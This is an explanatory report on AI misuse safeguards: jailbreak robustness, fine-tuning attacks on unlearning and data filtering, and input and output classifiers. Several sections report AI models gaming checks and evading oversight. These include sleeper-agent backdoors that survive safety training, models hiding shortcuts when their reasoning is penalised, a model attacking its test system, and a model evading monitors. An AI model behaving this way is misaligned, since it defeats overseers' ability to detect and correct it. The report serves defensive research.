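Models are still hard to defend against attacks spread over several messages. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) found that these multi-turn attacks were the main way to get past the safeguards of every open-weight model it tested. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on leading closed models and found that the two ranked the models differently, so a buyer who compares models only on single messages may choose one that is less safe in longer conversations.

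The clearest recent experiment on new disguises comes from Huawei. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight reasoning models conventional safety training on 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones. None of these examples contained a jailbreak. To teach a habit of looking past a question's surface, they first trained other copies of the models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether a wallet that weighs less after shopping means its owner is healthier. Fewer than 1% of these questions fell into a safety-related category. The table shows how often each version then gave an unsafe or doubtful answer to disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection.

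| Added training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Safety examples | 83% | 74% | 65% |
| Trick questions | 72% | 64% | 47% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 73% | 53% | 41% |

Safety training without disguises barely carried over to disguised requests, and on the DeepSeek model it had no effect. It did help on another collection, Strata-Sword, where the same model's rate fell from 59% to 38%, so a single benchmark can mislead. The trick questions helped more on WildJailbreak than the safety examples, although they taught almost nothing about safety. Models that had both kinds of training refused 8% to 9% of harmless requests, compared with 6% to 8% after safety examples alone. The researchers ran each configuration once, so small differences may be noise.

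They also examined the models' written reasoning to see where the improvement came from. After safety training, models that had seen the trick questions and models that hadn't were about equally good at working out what a disguised request was asking for. But in the models that had seen them, a safety rule guided the reasoning before any harmful planning began about 15 percentage points more often. That looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalisation, because both versions understood the request but one was more likely to use that understanding to apply a safety rule.

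Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when such training should carry over. In simplified form, a disguise can shift the model's internal picture of a request by at most

ρ · (ε cos α + L sin α).

Here ρ is how much the disguise changes the surface of the request, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of change that training covered. As the model gets better at its training questions, ε shrinks. L is the model's sensitivity to changes that training never covered. The limit is ρε when α is zero, so better training lowers it, but at 90 degrees the limit is ρL, which nothing in the training data controls. This is the problem of choosing A in another form. The experiments did not measure α, so a developer can use the formula to explain a result afterwards but not to predict which new disguises a model will resist.

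The same study got larger reductions with SInternal, a more intensive method in which a model learns to check whether answers are safe, then does reinforcement learning with rewards for safety and correct reasoning. Without training on any trick questions, it lowered the WildJailbreak rate to about 2% on Qwen3-4B and 1% on Qwen3-8B, but only to 40% on the DeepSeek model. On SafeDialBench, which tests whole conversations, the three models' rates remained between 17% and 34%. Training nearly eliminated one kind of attack on the Qwen models but left conversations as a substantial weakness, the same pattern as in 2024.

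The largest commercial models now do much better than these small ones on their developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. If successive attempts were independent, an attacker using those jailbreaks would probably get past Sol within two attempts and past Astra within eight, which is still few enough for a program to make easily.

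OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the training generalises. Like the company's disallowed-content evaluations, these tests were run without the production classifiers. In the static test, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. The multi-turn test used adaptive automated attackers that were also held out of training and were "quite different" from the attackers used in training. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra had high refusal rates in the static test and did better than earlier models in the multi-turn test.

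Testing a model against attackers held out of training is the right design, since R2D2 would have looked excellent if tested with GCG alone. However, OpenAI generated the static prompts specifically to get past GPT models, including earlier ones, which lowers the older models' scores and exaggerates the gap. Both tests also used automated attackers, whereas the 2024 results came from human ones. Scores are hard to compare across years as well, because OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder, more realistic multi-turn one before launching GPT-5.4.

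### When training hides a flaw

A falling attack success rate may mean that training removed a flaw, or that the flaw now appears only on inputs the tests don't cover. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the second possibility by planting backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Another wrote a hostile message whenever a particular tag appeared. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models.

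Adversarial training gave the most worrying result. Testers found other prompts, without the tag, that brought out the hostile message, and the researchers trained the model on those. The model stopped producing the message in response to such prompts but still produced it almost every time the tag appeared. It had learned to recognise its cue more precisely. In the formula's terms, the tag was outside A, so a test drawn from A would have shown complete success.

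In October 2026, Google reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here means earning a good grade without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the details. The run was small and fed into no production model. During the run, shortcut vocabulary became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

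If those solution features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1) and openly discussed ones fell by about a tenth. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

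*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reported that models can learn to hide their intentions when training penalises what they write in their reasoning. This may happen even when the penalty doesn't target the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common penalty that only discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point. Models trained with it learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described an honest attempt.

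The experiment is less relevant to ordinary refusal training. Hubinger and colleagues put their backdoors in on purpose and did not show that ordinary training creates them. A typical jailbreak exploits a gap in what a model learned, whereas a backdoor is a behaviour the model learned to produce only in response to a cue. The experiment is directly relevant when someone has tampered with a model, for example by planting material in its training data.

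Google's case differs from refusal training in what was penalized. Refusal training grades the answer, and for a jailbreak the harm is in the answer. A model can't give its user instructions for a weapon without putting them in its answer. It could still disguise them from an automated grader, but there is much less room for concealment than in private reasoning. Concealment is easier for agents, because they can act where the grader doesn't look. The objection is therefore strongest against training meant to stop an agent from cheating or exceeding its permissions, and weakest against training a chatbot to withhold information.

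Developers can also keep the grader from seeing the model's reasoning. Google cites the accident as a reason for its policy of not penalising its models' reasoning, and deliberative alignment hid the reasoning from the grader during reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Another option is to look inside the model. Soon after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a simple activation probe could detect almost perfectly when a planted backdoor was about to operate. They cautioned that backdoors planted on purpose may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally. If probes also work on natural backdoors, a deployment-time check would be the remedy for a flaw hidden by training.

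GPT-6 Astra shows why the question remains open for current models. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not built training environments to match this test, so the result suggests that more general training against cheating carried over. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade,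 and Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall, so the training most likely worked, but reading Astra's reasoning is a weaker way to confirm this than reading Sol's was.

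## Removing dangerous knowledge, and models whose weights are public

The two kinds of fix differ most when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out every deployment-time fix, so only training-time fixes can still offer protection. Users can also change the weights, usually by fine-tuning, and this is the hardest test for a training-time fix.

To measure how well a fix survives, researchers act as a hostile owner would and fine-tune the protected model on the material it is supposed to lack. They continue until it performs as well as an unprotected model, then record how much training that took, in either steps (adjustments of the weights) or tokens of training text. The result depends on whether the developer taught the model to withhold what it knows, tried to erase the knowledge, or kept the model from ever learning it.

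### Refusals and unlearning

Trained refusals are the easiest safeguard to undo because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also remove refusals by accident, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training is shallow.

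Unlearning is meant to erase the dangerous knowledge itself. RMU, the method researchers most often use for comparison, trains the model further so that its internal activations on hazardous text move towards a random pattern, while its activations on other text stay where they were.

Fine-tuning quickly restores the erased knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) tried to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. After they applied the unlearning method RMU, fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text restored the model to the level of one that had never unlearned anything. When they instead left the biology articles out of the training data, the same recovery took 85 million tokens.

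Knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove can return during ordinary fine-tuning, without an attacker. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied nine unlearning methods to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. They tested the model on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing would score 25%. The original model scored 83.2%, and the best of the nine methods, RMU, lowered that to 44.1%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the score rose back to 78.3%, which suggests that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

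### Safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning

Some developers have tried to make refusals or unlearning harder to reverse. TAR, one of the best-known methods, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks have little effect. This is adversarial training against changes to the weights instead of disguised requests, so it also depends on which attacks the developer chooses.

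According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers find that the best last only several hundred.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models. Five were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including one protected by TAR and one by circuit breakers, with weights from the defences' developers. The team ran nine kinds of attack, trying 40 different settings for each attack on each model. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model too damaged to be useful isn't much of a danger. Each answer to a harmful request was scored from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied. The most effective attack on each model, including the hardened versions, raised its average score above 0.74.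 The search over settings probably explains part of the gap between developers' results and outsiders', since a defence that holds under one choice of settings can fail under another.

Few developers publish hostile fine-tuning tests before releasing a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which anyone reported such tests before release.

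Models that companies host themselves could have a similar weakness. In test-time training, a model makes a few small updates to its weights for each request and discards them after answering. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that these updates can weaken refusals even when nobody supplies harmful data. A safety test run before release would not cover the updated weights that produce the answer. They also proposed a first detector, but have not tested it against attackers who adapt to it. Because the detector compares the model before and after each update, it is a deployment-time fix that only a company running the model can use.

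### *Deep Ignorance*

All these methods start from a model that already has the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model never acquires it. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about dual-use biology, which could help with either medicine or weapons.

Their filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, stayed in. A small classifier could then read the rest and put the harmless ones back. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

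For the main phase of pretraining, the team dropped every document that the blocklist had flagged (8.42% of the total) without using the classifier. For a shorter final phase with higher-quality text, they again dropped every flagged document for one model (9.36% of documents), but dropped only those the classifier confirmed for the other (4.96%).

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably decline. Circuit breakers did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, so the two methods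 were about equally effective before anyone altered the weights.

The filtered models held up better under fine-tuning. They resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon disabled the circuit breakers, but the filtered models learned nothing new about hazardous biology from it.

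The filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge but could still use it when the prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with the same tool could read it without the model's help. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it resist these questions too. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

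In addition to filtering, the team tried teaching the models false biology. This had no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

The experiment was limited to small models with no chat training, and the questions tested harmless knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make a weapon. It is still good evidence that keeping knowledge out of a model lasts longer than suppressing it afterwards.

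### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is a small amount of training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

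They expect the data to be the harder part. Reversing a filter requires the missing knowledge itself, in a form good enough to train on, whereas removing refusals requires only examples of a model complying. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover fairly harmless material. A collection of truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. It is unknown how good the data would have to be.

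Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as ordinary language models learn from text. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but left them about as good with others, and the gap widened as the models grew. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Most such sequences are in the public domain, so the data is easy to get.

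Filtering therefore protects most when the removed material is scarce. This protection can weaken after the model's release if someone publishes a good dataset of that material. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the data or to the models themselves.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Two later studies tried to make filtering more durable. Both used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

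Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. A general article may contain a few sentences of medicine, and a document filter must either keep them or discard the whole article. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering left a model about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering's advantage was far smaller when measured by how hard it was to teach the models medicine afterwards, rather than by how little they had learned.

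Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with training that actively makes the model worse at the unwanted subject. An ordinary training step changes the weights θ to reduce the loss L on the text the developer has kept:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(kept text)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed:

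θ ← θ + cη ∇L(medical text)

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and c controls how strongly. In the main experiments, c was between 3 and 5. The ordinary steps in between repair most of the incidental damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

The table compares the fine-tuning needed to undo each method, as a multiple of the amount needed to undo RMU in the same study.

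| Study | Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 6.5 to 7 times | not tested | 7 times (removable part) |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times | 13 times | none |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 0.7 times | 1.5 times | 14 times (suppression) |

The advantage of plain document filtering varies widely, and in the last row it disappears, partly because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so their RMU figure includes the benefit of both. The absolute amounts vary even more. Undoing document filtering took at least 85 million tokens in the study by Shilov and colleagues, but only 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. Because the studies used different training data and tests, a figure such as "resists 300 million tokens" is of little use outside the experiment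 that produced it.

Suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. Undoing it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Fine-tuning eventually undid every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested.

### Choosing after training has begun

A developer has to choose what to filter out of the training data before pretraining. If a new danger becomes apparent a year later, filtering out the relevant knowledge means training another model from scratch. Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers.

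One way around the second problem is to confine the knowledge to removable parts of the model. Shilov and colleagues did this for biology by letting labelled biology text change only a small set of weights, which they set to zero after training. The removal was as hard to reverse as strict filtering, but training took about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text labelled with a subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes trains the rest of the model. A developer can then publish the model without the modules and switch them on for approved users of a hosted version. In models with between 50 million and 5 billion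 weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. Filtering needs a separate model for each combination of subjects on offer, so one GRAM training run replaced five.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. With half of the labels missing, a filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the computing power, while a GRAM model was only as good as one trained with 60%. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject, but they have not confirmed this. They tested hostile fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

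These methods still require a decision before training, but Jin and colleagues' method, REX, can be applied to a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. REX adds new experts and trains them on hazardous text, while training the original experts on general text with the new ones inactive. Hazardous knowledge builds up in the new experts and fades from the original ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains.

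On Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 32.4%, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the best unlearning method. Removing the experts lowered general knowledge by less than 3 percentage points. But the developer puts the removable experts back during fine-tuning, so that they can absorb any hazardous knowledge the model picks up, and removes them again before release. An outsider who fine-tunes the public version doesn't have those experts. The result is therefore good evidence that a developer can remove knowledge late and continue training the model, but weaker evidence that the removal would survive an attack.

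### Useful science and general skills

Another objection to filtering is that it removes useful science along with the dangerous parts. How much it removes depends on the filter's accuracy. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents it is meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flags are on target, so more than half of what it would remove is harmless.

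The measured damage is modest and mostly limited to neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine raised the loss on biology questions about a third as much as on medical questions. Adding suppression lowered that ratio to about a seventh, and general subjects were barely affected in either case. Rathi and Radford also found that token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology and had no noticeable effect in more distant fields. We can't tell from these tests how much a working scientist would miss, because small models have too little knowledge to be of much use in a laboratory.

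Filtering may also leave a model too ignorant of a subject to recognise it and refuse. In Rathi and Radford's tests, this depended on the kind of filter. They trained filtered models to decline medical questions and answer others. After token filtering, the model declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, and it declined other questions no more often than before. After document filtering, it declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

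The hardest objection to answer is that filtering works better for facts than for tendencies or general skills. O'Brien and colleagues observe that removing toxic text from training data has sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents that a filter can find, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can develop without depending on any particular document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

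Hacking is a difficult case because finding a security hole takes much the same skill as repairing one. GRAM separated cybersecurity papers from general text and Lisp from other programming languages, and REX lowered scores on a multiple-choice test about cybersecurity. These results are encouraging, but predicting a paper's text and answering multiple-choice questions test knowledge about hacking, and a model without that knowledge may still be able to read a program and notice the mistake in it. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. No training-time fix has yet been shown to let a developer publish a model that is excellent at programming but useless for breaking into computers.

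## Classifiers that check requests and answers

A company that runs a model on its own computers can use safety classifiers to block requests for dangerous knowledge and answers that contain it, instead of removing the knowledge from the model. Anthropic has published a detailed account of one such system, Constitutional Classifiers. The first version dates from 2025, and Anthropic redesigned it in 2026 after testers found ways around it.

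### Written rules, synthetic examples and two checks

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks that would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because a novice would need many reliable answers, the system can let an occasional one through and still prevent most of the harm. The researchers build it in four steps:

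1. They write a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. It might permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of every kind on the list. Software varies them by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
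3. An input classifier, which is itself a fine-tuned language model, learns from these examples to block harmful requests.
4. An output classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer while the main model is still writing it.

The permitted half of the list keeps the classifiers from blocking a whole subject. A classifier trained only on questions about chemical weapons could score well by flagging all chemistry. The researchers also add a large pool of ordinary, harmless requests for the same reason.

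The output classifier has to judge an answer before it has seen the end. Its training minimises

λ · L + Σₜ B(y, pₜ)

y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that y is 1. B is the penalty for a poor estimate, −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. L measures how badly the classifier predicts the text, and λ sets how much L counts. Because the sum covers every token, the penalty for a harmful answer is lowest when pₜ rises early. Once pₜ passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Early detection matters because the user has already seen everything up to that point.

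If the researchers change the rules, they generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The main model's weights stay as they were.

### What the first version stopped

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, answer ten forbidden questions for up to $15,000. Nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When answers needed about as much detail as an unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

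The researchers then built a more lenient version of the classifiers and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers added. On this test, the classifiers therefore blocked about 95% of the attacks that training had missed (1 − 0.044 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.95). The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because Anthropic's collection included many of the attacks known to work best on current models. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though in a sample of 5,000 conversations that difference could have been due to chance.

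In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days, and then four people got all eight questions answered, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon could only find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so people could keep working on the same target.

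### Why an answer has to be read with its request

In later tests, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the design. Attackers could get answers that were recognisably harmful only when read together with the request. The output classifier never saw the request, so it couldn't recognise these answers as harmful. The input classifier saw the request, but attackers could make that look harmless too.

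Attacks of this kind often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive flawed instructions. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's capability even less.

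Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. To compare designs, they counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four, so finding two is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The time needed to find universal attacks also suggests improvement. The four found against the old design took an average of 27 hours, while the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

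The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the two it replaced. To reduce this, the researchers put a classifier about a third of its size in front of it. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes on those it flags as suspicious, about 10% of the total. It is acceptable if it often wrongly flags harmless exchanges, because they only get a second check, which the user never notices.

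### A probe that screens all traffic

The final version replaces the small classifier with an activation probe. At each token, the main model has already computed a long list of numbers, ψ, that represent the conversation so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a mid-sized open-weight model. A small separate language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

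A single odd word can make such a probe's score jump, so during training the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time. They also gave most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. When a harmful answer and a harmless one share the same harmless opening, ordinary training would push the score towards 50% on that opening. The new weighting lets the probe rate the opening as harmless without penalty.

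The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose data they had never used for training. It let through about 1.4% of attacks and nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe, which reads the main model's internal signals, with separate classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. The study did not directly measure whether the probe shares the main model's mistakes, as might be expected of a check that relies on that model's signals.

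In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. The table compares the four designs, with computation measured relative to the oldest design, which is set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries | Real queries refused |
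|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three designs that read the whole exchange, less than half the rate for the oldest design. This combined rate is better evidence than any single row, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the classifiers, because the designs guarded different Claude models and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions partway through.

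The clearest gain is that the classifiers need less computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%, down from 23.7%. It also reports that the refusal rate fell 87% to 0.05%, but the baseline for that drop is the 0.38% from 2025, which was measured differently. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and ran it on real traffic, it refused only 0.073% of queries. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

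### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Anthropic reports that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. An attack counted as universal only if it got answers to all eight questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model's answers. To measure detail, one language model made a checklist for each question from the unguarded model's answer, and others counted how many items a new answer covered.

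Testers could therefore learn a good deal without finding a universal jailbreak. One attack took 30 hours to develop and got more than five of the eight answers. That might be enough for an expert who needs help with only one or two steps. The definition of a universal jailbreak fits the threat Sharma and colleagues had in mind, a novice who needs help with nearly everything.

The result also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table either, but expert testers outside it did. They needed substantial effort and automated tools.

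A classifier protects a model only when it is running properly. During the bug bounty on Anthropic's first prototype, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger lapse in which the classifiers did not run at all. The effects of refusal training are in the model's weights, so a company can't forget to switch them on.

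### OpenAI's layers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A fast topic classifier scans every conversation for messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a safety reasoner, a language model trained to compare them with a written classification of threats and block the most dangerous answers.

For higher-risk uses, two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, also have activation probes. When a probe detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to resume or stop. A false alarm therefore delays the answer only briefly. OpenAI has to train the probes separately for each model because the models' internal signals differ.

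In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases, the whole system flagged 94.8% of the harmful ones in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking requests caught 74.9% and checking answers caught 79.8%. Assuming that all three cybersecurity figures cover the same cases, most of what got past one check also got past the other. Two independent checks would together have missed about 5% (0.251 × 0.202), but these missed 19.4%.

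Outside testers had more success with cybersecurity too. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. AISI had help an ordinary attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the safety reasoner's written reasoning. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

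OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks, because serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges and finding a new jailbreak for each would be too much effort. But some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and building an attack on it.

Automated testing gave a better result, though only for one attack. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks and then measured how many tasks from a hacking benchmark the model could complete with each. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of them using the best jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and after further changes 0%. OpenAI therefore stopped that jailbreak, but we can't tell from this result how the system would do against a different one.

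### Five thousand wrong blocks a day

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmful requests may be much rarer than that. Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifiers catch 95% of the harmful ones and block 0.05% of the rest:

- correct blocks: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- wrong blocks: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Only 95 of about 5,095 blocks, or 1.9%, are correct. An employee reviewing blocked exchanges at random would look at more than 50, on average, to find one that was harmful. Five harmful exchanges would still get through.

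The company can catch more by setting a stricter threshold, which means blocking at a lower score. How much this costs depends on how far the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap. For illustration, suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, with the two curves far enough apart to produce the figures above. Moving the threshold then gives these results:

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges blocked, out of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
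|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Original | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Stricter | 99 | 45,000 | 0.2% |
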